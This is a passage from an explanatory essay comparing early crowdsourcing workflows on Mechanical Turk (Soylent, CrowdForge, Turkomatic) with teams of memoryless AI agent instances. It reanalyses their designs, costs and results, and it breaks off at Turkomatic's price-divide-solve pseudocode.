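# Crowdsourcing workflows as a precedent for memoryless AI agent workers

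## Crowd workers, model instances and two ways of comparing them

In a crowdsourcing workflow, a person or program splits a complex job, such as shortening an essay, into tasks that take seconds or minutes, pays many strangers on an online market to do them, and gives some workers' answers to other workers to use in their own tasks. Between 2010 and 2012, researchers built several such systems, among them Soylent, CrowdForge and Turkomatic, and measured how good the results were.

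People who build AI agents have taken a new interest in these systems. An agent is a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) that works on a task by reading and writing text and operating other software. Developers now run many copies of one model on a single project, and each copy starts with only the text it is given. A crowd worker who picks up one small task from a large job is in much the same position. Other developers have instead organized their agents like a company, with job titles and managers.

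### How Mechanical Turk worked

All three systems hired their workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that Amazon opened in 2005 and closed permanently on September 30, 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026). It was named after an eighteenth-century chess-playing machine that a human master secretly operated. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, described the service as "artificial artificial intelligence", a phrase that also appears in Mint's *Amazon shuts down Mechanical Turk* (2026). The phrase fit because a program could send out a question that people find easy and computers find hard, and get an answer back as if software had produced it.

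The requester, who posted the work, could be a company, an organization or a single person. Each unit of work was called a human intelligence task (HIT), which researchers also call a microtask. One of Amazon's examples was naming the color of a car in a photo. Amazon advised requesters to break up a project before posting it, so that sorting 10,000 images became 10,000 tasks with hundreds of people working on them at once. For each task, the requester wrote directions, set a reward and a time limit, and chose how many different workers should answer. If several workers answered the same question, the requester could compare their answers. The requester could also limit a task to workers with certain qualifications, such as a location or a good record on that requester's earlier tasks.

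Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk chose tasks from a list after reading the title, pay and time allowed. Amazon warned requesters that posting a task did not guarantee that anyone would do it. The site told workers that if they ran out of time, it would offer the task to someone else. The requester either approved an answer, which released the payment, or rejected it. If the requester did neither within a set period, the site approved it. By the time an answer was approved or rejected, the worker had moved on, perhaps to a different requester. A different worker could do each step of a forty-step job.

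Most tasks paid a few cents. Pew Research Center reported that pay ranged from nothing to $60 per task, with a commission for Amazon on top. *The Future of Crowd Work* (Kittur, Nickerson and colleagues, 2013) cited reports that workers earned about $2 an hour on average, with no benefits or worker protections. Even so, more than 500,000 people had signed up at one point.

### What an instance is

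A language model consists of weights, a very large set of numbers. Training determines their values, which then stay fixed in ordinary use. To run the model, a program gives it a stretch of text, called the context, and the model computes a probability for each possible next word fragment. The program randomly picks one fragment according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. An instance is one such run, with its own context. Because the picks are partly random, two instances with identical contexts can give different answers.

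A run does not change the model's weights. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training models with collective rewards, points out that this holds for earlier agent teams, even those that choose their own structure as they work. Whatever one instance worked out is lost unless a program saves it and puts it into the next instance's context.

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) includes a short proof that a single model instance can replace a workflow of several agents that all run on the same model. At each step, the workflow picks an agent, gives the model that agent's instructions and the history so far, and adds the reply to the history. A single instance can do the whole job by switching to each agent's instructions when that agent would have acted. With the same history and sampling settings, the finished transcript has the same probability distribution either way, so a reader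 could not tell from it how many instances had written it. This shows that little besides context distinguishes one instance from another. When the agents' contexts overlap heavily, the single instance often costs less to run too, because it can reuse the computation already done on the shared text.

The proof requires the single instance to see the same history as the agents it replaces, but agents in many teams do not share their full history with each other. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026), which compares agent teams with networks of computers, each agent has its own local context and only a partial view of the task and the team. This is partly because contexts have a maximum length, and a very long project will not fit in one.

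### Two kinds of forgetting

Here, a memoryless worker is one that brings nothing from earlier tasks in the project except what the system passes on. Crowd workers remembered and learned, and they fit this description only because of how requesters used them. Kittur and colleagues surveyed workers in India and the United States, who had completed an average of 6,562 and 9,019 tasks on the site, respectively. The survey admitted only people with more than 500 approved tasks, and the totals varied enormously, so the averages describe experienced workers. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, recounts turning to the site in 2015, when illness forced her to work from home, and relying on it as a full-time job.

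The workflows made almost no use of that experience. A requester could not count on the same person coming back, so every task page had to make sense to someone who had never heard of the project. Workers did build up reputations in the market that helped requesters find careful people, but these contained no record of decisions made at earlier steps. Kittur and colleagues warned that requesters might come to treat workers as "exchangeable and untrustworthy", with skills that never grow.

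A model instance's forgetting is literal, since it starts with extensive general knowledge from training but has no information about the project beyond its context. Developers can remedy this in ways that crowdsourcing requesters never could. Yan (2025), who works at Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, advised developers in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* to pass on full traces, the complete record of what an agent read and did, instead of single messages. A later post, *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026), described a simpler method, which is to copy the first instance's entire context and start the second from there. The second instance then has everything the first had, which is a more complete briefing than any employee can get, let alone a crowd worker with a two-minute task.

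Agents do not always use this option well. Yan also reports that manager agents tend to write instructions as if their subordinate agents shared their context when they do not, and that Cognition had to do dedicated work to correct this. Models also make worse decisions as their context grows, an effect known as context rot.

*WorkflowOps* (2026) applies "memoryless" to the orchestrator, the program or lead agent that hands out subtasks and combines the results. Most orchestrators plan each new job from scratch, without drawing on past successes. The paper's system keeps a table of how often each agent has followed another in past workflows and uses those frequencies to suggest the next plan. A crowdsourcing requester could similarly improve a workflow from one run to the next without getting to know the workers.

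### Crowd worker, employee and instance

The employee is the third figure in the comparison, because a firm is the other obvious pattern for a team of agents.

| | Crowd worker | Employee | Instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity over time | A lasting person behind an account; the requester may never meet the same one twice | The same known person for months or years | Lasts for one run; the weights behind it persist |
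| Memory of the project | What the task page shows, plus any chance recollection | Grows with the work, and colleagues share it | None at the start, then whatever the context holds, up to the full record if it fits |
| Skill | Varies, and the requester knows little about it | Known from hiring and past work; grows on the job | Broad and the same in every copy; fixed until further training |
| Differences between workers | Real differences of background, knowledge and care | Real, and the firm hires for them | Chance, different instructions or contexts, or a different model |
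| Motive | Pay for each approved task; free to leave | Salary, prospects, the risk of dismissal | No wage; conduct depends on training and context |
| Cost and speed | Cents per task; a workflow can take hours | A salary, within working hours | A fee per call; seconds per call, at any hour |
| Ability to be copied | None; the requester must recruit someone else | None; a successor has to learn the job | As many copies as the budget allows, each with the same context if wanted |

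The gap is easiest to measure in speed. In *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023), Grunde-McLaughlin, Lam and colleagues rebuilt Soylent's text-shortening procedure with OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo in place of the crowd. In this procedure, some workers find a passage to cut, others rewrite it and others check the result. A run with the model took 105 seconds on average and about 127 calls. The original crowd version took between 44 and 489 minutes and 158 to 362 workers. The crowd figures are ranges from the older paper, so the comparison is loose, but the crowd took at least 25 times as long. The same model took nine seconds when given one plain request to shorten the text.

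Recruiting a crowd worker also takes longer than starting a model instance. In Flash Organizations, a later system in which crowd workers hired other crowd workers, finding the right person took a median of 14 minutes with light screening and 15 hours with a stricter check. An orchestrator can start another instance with a single call.

The row on differences causes trouble for the crowd comparison. A requester who asked five people got five backgrounds without trying. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that a model's suggestions for improving a story were generic and repetitive, and that rewording the request did not help much, so they added steps that removed suggestions too similar to earlier ones. They note that they did not test this systematically, and the model is several generations old. The crowd was also losing some of its variety. Mint mentions 2023 research from Switzerland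 that found as many as 46 percent of Mechanical Turk workers using AI models to do their tasks. Such use can make workers' output more alike, according to *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*.

Memory is the most important row on the employee's side. People who work together build up shared memories of past successes and failures, and shared expectations about who does what. *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* (2025) treats these as the foundation for how a team works together later. The agents in that study showed weaker coordination and emerging leadership than human teams.

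Kittur and colleagues had already made a third comparison, likening each crowd worker to a processor in a large distributed system. They noted that processors are reliable and need no motivating, but could not match human flexibility. A model instance falls somewhere in between, since it needs no wage, like a processor, but can misunderstand an instruction, like a person. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* notes the same difficulty with the comparison, because traditional distributed systems theory often assumes well-defined kinds of failure, but a language model can fail by producing a fluent answer that is wrong.

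### Which precedent to use

People who design teams of model instances can draw on experience with crowdsourcing or with firms. Some favor crowdsourcing because its designers had already learned to get dependable work from workers who knew only what was on the task page. Others favor the firm because they think long projects need lasting roles, a hierarchy and a memory that outlives any one task. Skeptics think both comparisons mislead, because copies of one model are not a group of people. Some developers would rather avoid the choice by giving a single agent the full context.

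Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues make the most thorough case for crowdsourcing as a precedent. They reviewed 107 papers, 68 on crowdsourcing workflows and 39 on chains of calls to language models, and concluded that designers in both fields pursue the same goals with the same methods, apart from the choice of worker. The methods need adjusting, though, and the evidence that they transfer is mixed. In *LLMs as Workers in Human-Computational Algorithms?*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) replicated crowdsourcing pipelines with language models and found that success varied with the skills each subtask required and with how well the requester understood the model.

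More recent papers also use the firm as a model for organizing agents. *OrgAgent* (2026) is subtitled "Organize Your Multi-Agent System like a Company", and in *From Skills to Talent* (2026) tasks flow down from a chief executive or an outside client to agents that the paper calls talents. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) recommends borrowing from organization theory but describes a team of agents as "fundamentally different from a human organization".

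The skeptics mainly worry about correlated errors. A mistake that comes from the shared weights is likely to appear in many copies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers. Even *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd* (2026), which sets out to pool many answers from one model, calls those answers only "quasi-independent". Yan partly disagrees. He thinks two instances with separate contexts are not biased toward each other's work in the way that one person doing both jobs would be, because any common bias must come from training. His argument depends heavily on the assumption that training is now good enough for this bias not to matter much.

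Yan's earlier post used an invented example to argue for a single agent. An orchestrator splits the cloning of the mobile game Flappy Bird between two agents. One misreads its instructions and builds a background in the style of Super Mario Bros., the other builds a bird that moves nothing like the original, and a third agent has to combine the pieces. Yan argued that sending every agent the original request does not fully solve this, because each still makes small choices that the other cannot see. He advised developers to start with one agent and one continuous context. Ten months later he partly revised this view, writing that several agents can work on one task if the extra ones read, review and advise while a single agent does the writing.

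## How Soylent split editing into find, fix and verify

*Soylent* (Bernstein, Little and colleagues, 2010) presented a Microsoft Word add-in that let writers pay Mechanical Turk workers to edit their documents. Its Shortn feature trimmed text, Crowdproof looked for spelling, grammar and style mistakes, and the Human Macro passed on to workers whatever request the writer typed, such as putting a story into the present tense.

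Open-ended tasks, such as rewriting a sentence, have many acceptable answers. After working with 8,809 workers on 2,256 tasks, Bernstein and colleagues estimated that roughly 30 percent of the results of open-ended tasks were poor, which they called the "30% rule". At that rate, a writer would have to check every line of an edited page.

*Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, published a shorter version of the paper in 2015 with an introduction by Kittur (2015), the first author of *The Future of Crowd Work*. In the shorter version, Bernstein and colleagues explained why test questions with known answers, a common safeguard when collecting votes or labels, are of little use for editing: a rewrite has no single correct answer to compare it with.

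### The Lazy Turker and the Eager Beaver

Bernstein and colleagues blamed much of the bad work on uneven effort and described two types of worker at opposite extremes. The Lazy Turker ("Turker" is a nickname for a Mechanical Turk worker) does as little as possible to get paid. One such worker had to proofread an error-filled paragraph from a high school essay on *Of Mice and Men*. The worker corrected the spelling of "comradeship" by adding one letter and left the other mistakes alone. "Comradeship" was the only word in the paragraph that a browser's spell checker would have underlined.

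The Eager Beaver does too much. Another worker, asked to reword a phrase in the same essay, replaced "dominant" with ten adjectives in a row, from "principal" to "critical". The sentence was no longer grammatical, and the writer would have had to pick one adjective. Eager Beavers also left stray comments in documents or reformatted paragraphs that nobody had asked them to touch.

Bernstein and colleagues thought both kinds of worker wanted a clear way to show the requester that they had done the job. When the instructions are vague, the Lazy Turker does the least that will show some work, and the Eager Beaver does more than necessary to show it. A narrower task helps with both because it leaves less room to do too little or too much.

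Workers who meant well also added mistakes. In the same set of essay paragraphs, some cut the novel's title to *Of Mice*, some replaced old grammar errors with new ones, and some called the book a movie. These errors are more serious in a workflow because the next worker may build on them.

### One paragraph through the three stages

To control this, Bernstein and colleagues devised Find-Fix-Verify, a pattern that uses separate tasks to choose what to change, make the change and judge it. Both Shortn and Crowdproof used it. Bernstein and colleagues illustrate Shortn with a short description of Soylent. The first sentence describes Soylent as a prototype, and the second lists its main tasks. Shortn split a text into paragraphs and sent each one through the stages separately.

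In the Find stage, ten workers each had to mark at least one part of the paragraph that could be shortened without changing its meaning. The program kept a passage if at least 20 percent of the workers (two of the ten) marked it. Even this low threshold discards passages that only one person picked and reduces the influence of Lazy Turkers, who tend to mark something near the top. In the illustration, the passage that went forward included the words "is a prototype".

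In the Fix stage, five workers saw the same paragraph with that passage highlighted. They could read the whole paragraph but edit only the sentences that contained the passage. They also voted on whether to delete the passage, and if they voted to delete it, the program added a blank to the list of possible replacements. In the illustration, one worker replaced "is" with a comma to join the two sentences, another produced the phrase "a prototypes", and a third changed "prototype" to "test".

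Five attempts are usually enough to produce something usable, even under the 30% rule. If workers made errors independently, the chance that all five rewrites were poor would be 0.3 to the fifth power, or about 0.2 percent. With three workers, the minimum Shortn accepted, it would be 2.7 percent.

Five new workers did the Verify stage. The program barred everyone who had worked on the Fix stage for that paragraph, so nobody could vote on their own rewrite. The workers saw all the different rewrites in random order, with changes in color and deletions struck through. Each worker had to pick at least one rewrite with significant spelling, grammar or style errors and at least one that significantly changed the meaning. The program removed any rewrite that a majority had flagged. In the illustration, the version with commas survived, and the text became "Soylent, a prototype crowdsourced word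 processing interface, focuses on three tasks".

Once the crowd had finished, the program had a list of approved rewrites for each passage. The writer chose a length with a slider, and the program picked one of the available wordings for each passage so that the whole text was as long as possible without exceeding that length. This is a knapsack problem, named after the puzzle of filling a bag of fixed size from a collection of items, and standard methods can solve it quickly.

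Each task page held one paragraph and one instruction, plus a highlight or a list of rewrites where the stage needed it. The program carried everything else from stage to stage. Workers did not need to know who had written the text, what the next paragraph was about or why an earlier worker had marked a passage.

### Why finding and fixing are separate tasks

Bernstein and colleagues separated finding problems from fixing them, although it would have been cheaper to let the person who spots a problem repair it. They argued that a Lazy Turker who can choose what to fix will always choose the easiest thing, so most of the paragraph would get no attention. If the Find stage has already chosen the passage, the same Lazy Turker has to work on it or give up the payment.

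Soylent also split the work so that it could merge the edits. If ten people each edited the whole paragraph, the program would have ten different paragraphs and no reliable way to match edits that addressed the same problem. Soylent tied each rewrite to a specific passage, so it could group the alternatives, put them to a vote and offer them to the writer in a menu.

Separating the Verify stage had a different purpose, which Bernstein and colleagues described in the 2015 version as putting workers in "productive tension", with one group proposing changes and another looking for faults in them. The stage also took more time and money, and they suggested that a writer in a hurry could use fewer checkers or skip it.

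### What the tests measured

Bernstein and colleagues ran Shortn on five texts: a blog post, a published research paper, a draft of another paper, a rambling e-mail and a piece of dense technical writing. The shortest versions that passed the votes were between 78 and 90 percent of the original length, with the e-mail shrinking the most and the draft paper the least. Workers did best at cutting padding, such as shortening "are going to have to" to "have to". When the researchers repeatedly fed the shortened blog post back through the system, it was less than half its original length after three rounds. They judged that it was still readable and had lost no major content, but they tried this on only one text.

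Shortening a paragraph cost $1.41 on average. The Find stage, which identified about two passages, cost $0.55 at eight cents a worker. Rewriting the passages cost $0.48, and checking the rewrites cost $0.38. The researchers estimated that the same paragraph would have cost $0.30 if each task had paid one cent. In their experience, lower pay slowed the later stages but did not make the work worse.

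The paper's worker counts are hard to reconcile with these prices. It reports that the blog post took 158 workers and cost $4.57, but the cheapest task paid four cents, so $4.57 could cover at most 114 tasks. The other four texts have the same problem. The worker counts are probably too high, or include people who were never paid for a finished task.

Most of the time was spent waiting for workers. Summed across the three stages, the median work time was 118 seconds and the median wait for workers to accept the tasks was 18.5 minutes. Even the fastest paragraph took 44 minutes, because a stage could close only after enough workers had finished, at least six for Find and three each for Fix and Verify. Each stage also had a 20-minute limit, after which the program moved on if it had the minimum. Most paragraphs took roughly an hour, the total of the three limits. The technical text was the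 slowest, at 132 minutes or more per paragraph.

To test Crowdproof, the researchers marked 49 errors by hand in five more texts. Crowdproof caught 33 of them (67 percent) and fixed 29. Word's own checker caught 15. The two tended to find different errors, and together they caught 40. Proofreading cost an average of $3.40 a paragraph, more than shortening, because these texts needed more repairs.

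The comparison with Word is somewhat unfair, because the researchers chose one of the five texts for being full of errors that Word's grammar checker misses. Crowdproof caught all nine errors in that text. If Word caught none of them, Crowdproof's lead on the other four texts was smaller, with 24 of 40 errors found to Word's 15. The researchers also defined a catch generously, counting any error inside a passage that workers had marked, whether or not any of them had noticed it.

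The Human Macro gives an idea of how well the crowd worked without the three stages. Ten students and office staff, and one of the researchers, wrote requests in their own words, and five workers carried out each one with no vote afterwards. On average, workers understood the request and made an honest attempt 88 percent of the time, but only about 71 percent of the results were flawless. Some workers missed one verb when changing a story to the present tense, or found a suitable photo but didn't prove that its license allowed reuse, as the request also required.

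These figures fit the 30% rule, though "poor" covers several kinds of failure. In Shortn's tests it meant ungrammatical, while in the Human Macro's it meant anything short of perfect. Crowdproof's workers did worse, as 28 of the 62 different corrections they proposed (45%) were ungrammatical.

The tests don't show how much of the benefit came from the split itself. Bernstein and colleagues did not test a simpler arrangement on the same budget, such as having several workers edit the whole paragraph and others vote for the best version. Their results show that the three stages produced usable edits at a modest price, but the case for these three stages in particular rests on their account of how Lazy Turkers behave.

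### Are workers better at checking than at writing?

The design depends on the last group of workers recognizing bad work by workers like them. Bernstein and colleagues first wrote that workers were "anecdotally" better at judging suggestions than at producing them. After the Crowdproof test, they wrote that workers were "much better" at verification. Shortn's results allow a closer check, because the researchers examined all 126 rewrites for grammar and recorded the outcome of the vote on each.

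| | Ungrammatical | Grammatical | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrites before the vote | 37 | 89 | 126 |
| Removed | 19 | 15 | 34 |
| Kept | 18 | 74 | 92 |

The vote removed about half of the rewrites with grammatical errors and one in six of the good ones. The share with errors fell from 29 percent (37 of 126) to about 20 percent (18 of 92). Word's grammar checker alone caught 13 of the 37 errors, and the vote and Word together caught 24.

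Bernstein and colleagues reported an error rate of 26.1 percent for the vote, adding the 18 bad rewrites it let through to the 15 good ones it removed and dividing by 137. The divisor must be a mistake, because there were 126 rewrites. Dividing 33 by 137 gives 24.1 percent, while dividing it by 126 gives 26.2 percent, almost exactly the figure they reported. The 2015 version also uses 137.

The vote was wrong 33 times, an error rate of 26 percent, which is hardly better than the 37 errors a program would have made by approving every rewrite. But this comparison counts both kinds of mistake equally, and approving a bad rewrite is worse for a writer because it can put an error into the document, while removing a good one leaves one fewer option on the slider.

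The count may also be too harsh on the checkers. They had to flag rewrites that contained errors or changed the meaning, but the researchers scored only grammar. Some of the 15 grammatical rewrites that the vote removed may have changed the meaning, in which case removing them was right.

The wording of the task may explain some of the others. Each checker had to flag at least one rewrite for style errors, even if all of them were fine. If a passage had two good rewrites, five checkers who followed the instruction would cast at least five votes, so at least one rewrite would get three or more, a majority, and be removed.

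Crowdproof's checkers had an easier job and did better. They voted for the best correction, because Crowdproof needed a single default to show the writer. Nearly half of the proposed corrections were ungrammatical, but the winning ones fixed 29 of the 33 errors that Crowdproof had flagged. Voting for the best option works as long as one option is good and most voters recognize it, whereas screening has to catch every bad option.

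The four failures also came more from the Fix stage than from the vote. All four errors were in passages with at least one other mistake, and Lazy Turkers had fixed only the most obvious one. So Bernstein and colleagues' claim holds up well for choosing among several attempts, but when Shortn's checkers judged attempts one at a time, their error rate was close to that of the people whose work they were checking.

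Acosta, Zaveri and colleagues (2018) adapted the pattern to look for errors in DBpedia, a database of facts that software extracts from Wikipedia. They kept the separate Verify stage but dropped Fix, since they aimed only to detect faulty entries. In one version, Mechanical Turk workers both found and verified errors. In another, experts looked for errors through a contest, and Mechanical Turk workers checked what the experts had flagged. The researchers concluded that combining the two crowds was likely to work better than using either alone. This suggests that checking works better when the checkers differ from the people they are checking. Soylent's design could not show this, because it used one pool of workers for every stage.

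### Mistakes that came from splitting the work

Shortn sometimes introduced errors even when each worker made a reasonable cut. One sentence in the technical text described two parts of a computer key, the string of bits that a program uses to look something up. It gave each part's position in the key, followed by its name in parentheses. The Find stage marked passages in both halves of the sentence, so different workers shortened them. One worker kept the first part's name and cut its description, while the other kept the second part's description and cut its name. As a result, the two halves no longer matched.

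Neither worker could have foreseen this, because neither knew what the other was doing. The checkers could not catch it either, since they voted on the rewrites of one passage at a time. The program combined the chosen rewrites after the last vote, and the writer was the first person to read the result.

Deletions caused a similar but smaller problem. Workers in the Fix stage could vote to remove a passage, but the task did not let them edit the words on either side, so the cut often left a sentence without a capital letter or with the wrong punctuation. Bernstein and colleagues thought automatic correction could catch many of these errors. That is plausible for capitals and commas, but it would not have helped with the mismatched key.

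Workers also made mistakes because they lacked background knowledge. In a paragraph by a student learning English, none of them knew that "GUI" stands for a graphical user interface, so they could not tell that the student meant the plural. Crowdproof caught only 5 of the 12 errors in that paragraph, its worst result. In research papers, workers sometimes cut "In this paper we argue that", which looks like padding to an outsider but tells academic readers that the main claim is coming. *Soylent: A Word Processor with a Crowd Inside* suggested sending tasks to workers who had edited the same person's documents before, but the workflow relied on workers being interchangeable, and this would have made them somewhat less so.

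Splitting the work also limited what skilled workers could contribute. Bernstein and colleagues wrote in 2015 that Find-Fix-Verify makes each task manageable for an average worker but makes it difficult for a particularly skilled one to make large changes, and that experts may find the process frustrating. An editor who saw that a paragraph needed reordering had no task for suggesting it. Shortn left the removal of whole arguments or sections to the writer.

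Kittur identified the same limit in his introduction. He wrote that the pattern let a crowd edit text whose sentences have to flow together, without any worker needing to read the whole article, because it kept enough context around each passage for a local change. He warned that quality could suffer when an edit had to cover a large area or two separate places that depended on each other.

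## How CrowdForge and Turkomatic had workers divide the work

Soylent's designers decided how to split an edit before any worker saw the text. This fixed plan was enough because every paragraph posed the same kind of problem. The parts of an encyclopedia article or a comparison of family cars depend on the subject, so a designer who wants to handle any subject can't list them in advance. Somebody has to read the request and decide what the parts should be.

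In 2011, Kittur and three other researchers at Carnegie Mellon University presented CrowdForge. The designer set the order of the steps, and workers decided what the parts should be. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced Turkomatic at a workshop the same year and described it more fully in 2012. Turkomatic left nearly all the planning to the workers.

### Partition, map and reduce

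In February 2010, the CrowdForge team collected descriptions of 13,449 groups of tasks on Mechanical Turk. The most common payment was three cents, and most tasks were self-contained, such as naming the objects in a photo. A rare exception was the transcription company CastingWords, which cut recordings into overlapping segments, paid workers to transcribe them and other workers to check the transcripts, and used software to join the pieces.

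Software can cut a recording at a pause and join the transcribed text afterwards. But algorithms may not be good enough to divide and recombine more complicated jobs, as Smus, the team member who wrote the system's software, points out in the short account *CrowdForge*. The team therefore paid people to do those steps too.

The team took its vocabulary from MapReduce, Google's method for spreading a large computation over many machines. In the map phase, the machines apply the same operation to different pieces of the data at the same time. In the reduce phase, they combine the results. CrowdForge used three types of task:

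- In a partition task, a worker breaks a job into parts, for example by writing the outline of an article.
- In a map task, a worker does one small job on one part.
- In a reduce task, a worker combines several results into one.

The designer wrote a template for each task and chose the order. CrowdForge's software checked Mechanical Turk every few minutes. Once all the tasks in a stage had either come back or expired, it used the answers to post the next stage. If a worker's outline had seven headings, the software created fact-finding tasks for each one. The designer did not need to know the headings or their number in advance.

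### Five articles about New York City

To test CrowdForge, researchers had workers write encyclopedia articles about New York City. One worker wrote an outline, with headings such as "History" and "Geography". For each heading, several workers each submitted one fact and the web address of its source. Another worker turned the facts under that heading into a paragraph. The software then put the paragraphs one after another to form the article.

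The team separated the research from the writing, although it would have been simpler to have one worker per heading do both. It thought that researching and writing a paragraph was too much to ask in a market where people expected tasks to take a few minutes at most. The split also meant that the facts under each heading came from several people.

Workers could not see each other's answers, so two of them could submit the same fact. The team considered showing workers what others had written, but this would have given them more to read and might have steered them all toward the same ideas. An earlier experiment on Mechanical Turk had found that letting workers build on previous answers raised the average quality of writing and brainstorming, though a gain in transcription was not statistically significant.

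The team produced five articles, which averaged 658 words under 5.3 headings. On average, each article took 36 tasks and cost $3.26, or about nine cents a task. If one worker wrote each outline and one wrote each paragraph, about 30 of the 36 tasks were for collecting facts.

For comparison, the team paid eight other workers $3.05 each to write a whole article alone. Smus gives the payment as $3.26, but either amount is about what a whole group earned. The solo articles averaged 393 words, about 60 percent as long as the group articles.

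Fifteen new workers then rated each article on five-point scales for its use of facts, spelling and grammar, structure and personal appeal. The group articles scored 4.01 on average and the solo articles 3.75. The Simple English Wikipedia entry on New York City scored 3.95. The group articles also varied less in quality, with fewer poor ones.

The difference of 0.26 points is small, and the test compared only 13 articles. The team reported t = 2.17 and p = .05, but with 11 degrees of freedom the usual threshold for significance is t = 2.20, so the result falls just short. The evidence that the group articles were more consistent is a little stronger (p = .03).

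Length may explain some of the difference in ratings. A longer article has room for more facts, and use of facts was one of the four qualities people rated. A solo author earned the same $3.05 for a short article as for a long one, while the workflow kept requesting facts for every heading. This is still an advantage of the workflow, but its main contribution may have been getting people to do enough work.

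The topic also suited the method, because a section on the city's neighborhoods can stand next to one on its transport even if neither writer has read the other's. The team noted that its software could just join the paragraphs because they were fairly independent, and suggested that other kinds of article might need another reduce step to fit them together.

### One bad outline

One of the five group articles went wrong at the first step, when a single worker wrote a poor outline that every later worker built on. Workers collecting facts could not object to a heading, and workers writing paragraphs had only the facts for their own section.

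To test a way to reduce this risk, the team asked 20 workers to each write an outline for an article on the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill. It then put together 20 random sets of three outlines and gave each set to a different worker, who had to make one outline from the three. These workers could use anything in their set but could not add anything new.

Other workers then compared an original outline with a merged one and chose the one they thought would lead to a better article. To make sure they read both, the team also had them match up the elements the two outlines shared. They chose the merged outline 61 percent of the time.

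Merging seems to have been especially useful for avoiding bad outlines. In raters' comparisons, seven of the 20 originals won 35 percent of the time or less, and no merged outline did that badly. Three merged outlines did better than the best original, which won 74 percent of the time, and the best merged outline won 90 percent.

The team concluded that combining several workers' outputs can work better than simple voting. The experiment did not test this, because it compared an outline merged from three attempts with a single attempt, and nobody voted on the original outlines. A vote would also have had three attempts to choose from. If voters always picked the best of three outlines, it would be better than a fourth, randomly picked outline three times out of four. Real voters and raters make mistakes, so the actual rate would be lower, but the experiment can't show whether it would be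 above or below the merged outline's 61 percent.

Part of the gain may have come from workers copying the best of the three outlines they were given, which the team mentioned as the least that merging should achieve. Three merged outlines scored higher than every original, which suggests that some workers did more than copy, but with 20 outlines of each type, a few high scores could be luck.

### A table that no single worker would make

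In another test, the team wanted a table to help a family choose a car. One worker read a short description of a suburban family that drove two children to and from school and sometimes took road trips, then listed criteria for the car, such as safety and reliability. Another worker read the same description and listed cars to consider, such as the Honda Odyssey and the Ford Escape.

The software made an empty table from the two lists, with a cell for each combination of car and criterion. In the map tasks, workers looked for facts for one cell, such as the safety of the Honda Odyssey. In the reduce tasks, workers summarized the facts for a cell in one sentence. The table took 54 tasks and cost $3.70.

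The team also tried to hire one person to make a similar table and found nobody, even when it offered more than $3.70. It suggested that some complex tasks may never get done on a market like this unless the requester splits them up. The result doesn't show whether workers could have made the table, only that none would accept the job. A worker who spent an hour on it risked losing the whole payment if the requester rejected it, compared with a few cents for filling in one cell.

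The test had no ratings, so it shows that the workflow could produce a table but not how good the table was. Workers who filled in neighboring cells could also have used different measures. If one worker described the first car's safety by its crash-test score and another described the second car's by its number of airbags, both descriptions could be accurate, but the family could not use them to compare the cars' safety.

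### Turning a scientific paper into news

The CrowdForge team's hardest test, which they thought might fail, was to have workers turn a paper from *Science* into a newspaper article for the general public. The paper described an experiment with an artificial music market, in which people's choices of songs depended partly on what others had chosen. Few crowd workers would read a whole scientific paper for a few cents, but a worker who saw only part of it might misunderstand its main finding.

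Workers did much less of the dividing here. The team worked with two professional journalists to list the usual parts of a science story, such as an opening that gives the news, an account of what the scientists did and found, quotes from an author and an outside expert, and a section on what it means. They then designed a small workflow for each part, some of which took several attempts to get right. The 11 workflows had 31 subtasks, which took 262 answers from workers and cost about $100.

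The opening shows why the design took so long. The team first gave workers the paper and asked for the one thing a general reader needed to know about its finding, but this was too big a task. The team then gave them the abstract, where the scientists had already summarized their main points, along with the abstract of a different paper and a good news opening for it. Workers understood what to do much more easily from this example than from instructions.

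For the account of the research, workers in one task looked for the parts of the paper that described each experiment. Other workers then summarized one experiment each, again with an example to follow. They still had to read an experiment's entire description, and the team thought this step would have worked less well with longer or more complex experiments.

A journalist, the first author of the *Science* paper, a graduate student in a related field and a member of the CrowdForge team rated the results on a seven-point scale. The 16 openings scored between 1.25 and 6.25, and the eight research descriptions between 1.8 and 4.4. The journalist was impressed that 7 of the first 10 openings mentioned the main point, that social influence helps decide which songs succeed, even though the abstract gave it only one line.

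None of the openings or descriptions mentioned another important finding, that it was very hard to predict which songs would become popular. The paper's author said many real reporters had missed this too, and the journalist thought general readers might care less about it than scientists do. Either explanation is possible, but shortening the source for workers made such an omission more likely, because a worker who saw only the abstract could not judge what it had left out.

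The four raters, one of whom was a member of the team, judged openings and descriptions one at a time, so these results apply to separate parts of a story. The team suggested that a professional editor could turn the parts into an article. The best openings were much better than the worst, so someone still had to choose between them.

CrowdForge's designer had to specify every stage of a job in advance, which for the science story took two journalists and several rounds of trial and error. The system did not support recursion, so it could not split a part again by the same method if that part turned out to be too big. The next step was to ask workers to design the workflow.

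### Turkomatic's loop

*Collaboratively crowdsourcing workflows with turkomatic* (Kulkarni, Can and Hartmann, 2012) describes a system that took a request in ordinary language and paid workers both to plan the work and to do it. The table compares who made the main decisions in the three systems.

| Decision | Soylent | CrowdForge | Turkomatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which steps, in what order | Designer | Designer | Workers, inside a general loop |
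| What the parts are | Workers who mark passages | Workers who write outlines and lists | Workers who divide a task |
| When to stop dividing | Designer | Designer | Workers who judge whether one person can do a task |
| How to combine the results | Software, with the writer's choice of length | Workers, then software | Workers |

Turkomatic used the same loop for every request, which Kulkarni and colleagues called price-divide-solve. It has a merge step at the end:

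```
complete(task):
    PRICE:  ask workers whether one person could do the task for the pay
    if yes:
        SOLVE:  ask workers to do it
        return the solution
    if no:
        DIVIDE: ask workers to split it into subtasks
        for each subtask:
            complete(subtask)
        MERGE:  ask workers to combine the results
        return the combined result
```

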